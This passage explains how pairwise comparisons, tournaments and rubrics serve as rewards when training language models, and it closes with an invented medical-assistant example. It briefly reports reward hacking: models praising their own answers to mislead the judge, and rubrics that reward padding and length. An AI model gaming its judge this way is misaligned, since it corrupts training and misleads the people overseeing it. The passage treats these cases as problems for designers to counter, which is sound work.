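The first row favours pairs because its benchmarks ask which of two responses is better. The remaining rows are a fairer test. They compare three rewards used to train the same model on the same data, including the conventional reward model missing from Gunjal's experiment. Most of the gain from comparing pairs comes from Judgemark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was about one point. Jia and colleagues trained only one policy model, so a gain that small may not carry over to others.

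The system still depends on human comparisons, but far fewer of them. The researchers improved the general guideline by editing it repeatedly and keeping the edits that agreed best with about 2,000 labelled pairs. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%. With a judge of only 8 billion parameters, the system averaged 82.6 on the four benchmarks in the first row, compared with 77.6 for a reward model built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs. However, the system needs more computation. In the full training run, the judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the time.

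### Tournaments for agents

Comparing every response with a single random one gives a coarse ranking, especially if that response is very good or very bad. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a knockout tournament for agents doing open-ended tasks. It first compares every attempt with a fixed anchor attempt to get a rough order, then uses that order to arrange the matches so that the strongest attempts meet late. A group of 16 needs 15 comparisons for the rough order and 15 for the tournament. Without the rough order, the two best attempts would have a 47% chance of meeting before the final, even with a perfect judge.

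*ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this method and gives the formula that turns ranks into rewards. With the best attempt ranked 0 and the worst ranked $N-1$,

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

When 16 attempts are ranked in a strict order, the same adjustment as in GRPO always gives the best one a score of about +1.63 and the worst about −1.63. These scores are the same whether the attempts are nearly identical or very different, which solves the bunching problem but discards the size of the differences. They are also the same if every attempt fails, so a designer should remove any attempt that fails an absolute check before the tournament starts.

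Each round also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge picks the better attempt 80% of the time, the best of 16 attempts wins all four of its matches only 41% of the time. A designer can estimate the judge's accuracy beforehand on pairs where experts agree on the winner.

### Using comparisons to find the criteria

Comparisons can also help with writing a rubric, since noticing what one response has and another lacks is often easier than listing every desirable quality in advance. Fixed rubrics leave gaps that models can learn to exploit during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which models began to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice to come was the most relevant. This often misled the judge into marking the answer as relevant.

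Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with rubrics written by people and adds to them during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and GPT-4.1-mini grades each response against the extended rubric. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two benchmarks that measure how often a judge prefers the model's responses.

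| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria from pairs did better than criteria from single responses in every column, but most of the improvement on AlpacaEval comes from longer answers. Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, and none of that gain remains after adjusting for length. With the added criteria, the gain was 25 points, of which about 2 remain. About 3 points remain for a variant that drew the second response in each pair from the original model. Rubrics can reward length because a longer answer has more chances to meet each item. A designer can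 counter this with a criterion against irrelevant material, and some of the new criteria did penalise answers that listed too much.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond also rose, from 36.2% with the human-written rubrics to 38.1%. Again, none of the baselines was a reward model trained on comparisons. Rezaei and colleagues checked the judges against people, which few of these studies do. They collected human marks for responses to 500 general and 500 expert prompts and tested several models as judges. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.811 on the general prompts but only 0.768 on the expert ones, where mistakes are hardest for a designer to spot.

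*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train the model that writes the rubric. In its system, Rubric-ARM, one 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric for the prompt, and another of the same size uses the rubric to choose between two responses. The models take turns training, and both earn a reward when the choice matches the label in a preference dataset. Their average accuracy on ten sets of labelled comparisons was 74.8%, compared with 58.9% for the same base model prompted to do both jobs without this training.

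In one test, judge models compared answers to a question about whether a thumb war is violent. One model produced a confused judgment and chose neither answer, and another wrongly preferred a detailed answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM generated a "hard rule" that the response must address thumb wars and picked the answer that did.

A model trained with DPO on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM averaged 51.7 across AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compared with 47.9 when Skywork, a widely used conventional reward model, labelled the pairs. Both averages include scores with and without adjustments for length or style. The difference was largest on Arena-Hard with style adjusted (59.5 and 50.3) and smallest on AlpacaEval with length adjusted (42.5 and 41.5). The Skywork figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

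*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to images without training the judge. A model writes rubrics that explain why people preferred one image to another, discards those that don't reproduce that choice, and merges the rest into one. On a large set of human choices between images, this raised GPT-5's agreement with people from 72.4% to 76.1%. A reward model trained for the purpose scored 76.9%.

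A rubric learned from comparisons can inherit the annotators' biases. If they favour long answers, the model that writes the rubric earns reward for including "thorough detail" as a criterion. A designer can read that criterion and remove it, which isn't possible with a bare score.

### A medical assistant

An invented example shows how several kinds of feedback can work together. Suppose a company tests a new version of its medical assistant against the old one on 100 prompts. On 90 routine questions, the new version is slightly friendlier, which is worth 0.1 points each. On 10 emergencies, it reassures people who should go to hospital, which costs 5 points each. It wins 90% of the comparisons, but its total is 41 points lower:

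$$90 \times 0.1 - 10 \times 5 = -41.$$

The company can instead set a required rate for emergencies, such as sending at least 99% of them to emergency care. A reviewer only has to decide whether each response recommends it. If the assistant passes all of 299 independent tests, the company can claim "at least 99%" with 95% confidence, because a system with a true rate of 99% would pass them all less than 5% of the time ($0.99^{299} = 0.0495$). If it fails one test, the same claim requires 473 tests in total.

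To pass reliably, the assistant has to be much better than 99%. At a true rate of 99.9%, it would still fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time. If the company tests ten versions that each have a true rate of 99%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. It should therefore use new cases to retest any version that passes, as with leaderboard ratings. The cases also have to differ from each other and resemble real emergencies, since 299 rewordings of the same chest-pain question would barely test how the assistant handles strokes.

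Reviewer errors also weaken the claim. If a judge model misses half of the failures, 299 apparent passes support only "at least 98%". As with refusals, the company also needs a second rate, here a limit on the share of routine questions that the assistant sends to emergency care.

A rubric fits better for the medical content of routine answers, and HealthBench is a useful model for writing one. Its physicians wrote criteria for each conversation instead of a general list of virtues. Gunjal and colleagues report about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. In their own experiments, general lists worked worse because they missed what a particular question required. Under the instructions for the human-written rubrics in OnlineRubrics, each criterion should also be objective, cover a single point and make sense without further context.

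Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for a headache. The criterion "gives safe advice about painkillers" would leave too much to the judge's discretion. A physician could instead write two criteria: "says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" and "advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking it." An answer can state the risk correctly without recommending the right action, or the reverse.

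Having physicians write all the criteria is expensive, and in the HealthBench experiment model-written rubrics trained the assistant about as well (35.9% and 34.8%). But the model wrote those rubrics using reference answers, and Gunjal et al. describe HealthBench's ideal answers as vetted by clinicians. The company could ask physicians to write or approve one good answer per question, have a model draft the criteria, and ask a physician to check the essential ones.

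Tone is harder to define, so the company can use comparisons to judge it. Annotators should see pairs of routine answers that have passed the essential items and contain the same medical facts, and judge only which one they would rather receive. As with programs that pass their tests, the result can add a small bonus to the score. In a rubric with ten equally weighted items, a bonus of at most 0.05 can't make up for a missed item. These comparisons should exclude emergencies, since a calmer answer may win by making the problem sound less urgent.

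The new version would still get credit for its friendlier answers to the 90 routine questions. The company could keep those answers as training examples and do more work on how the assistant handles emergencies.
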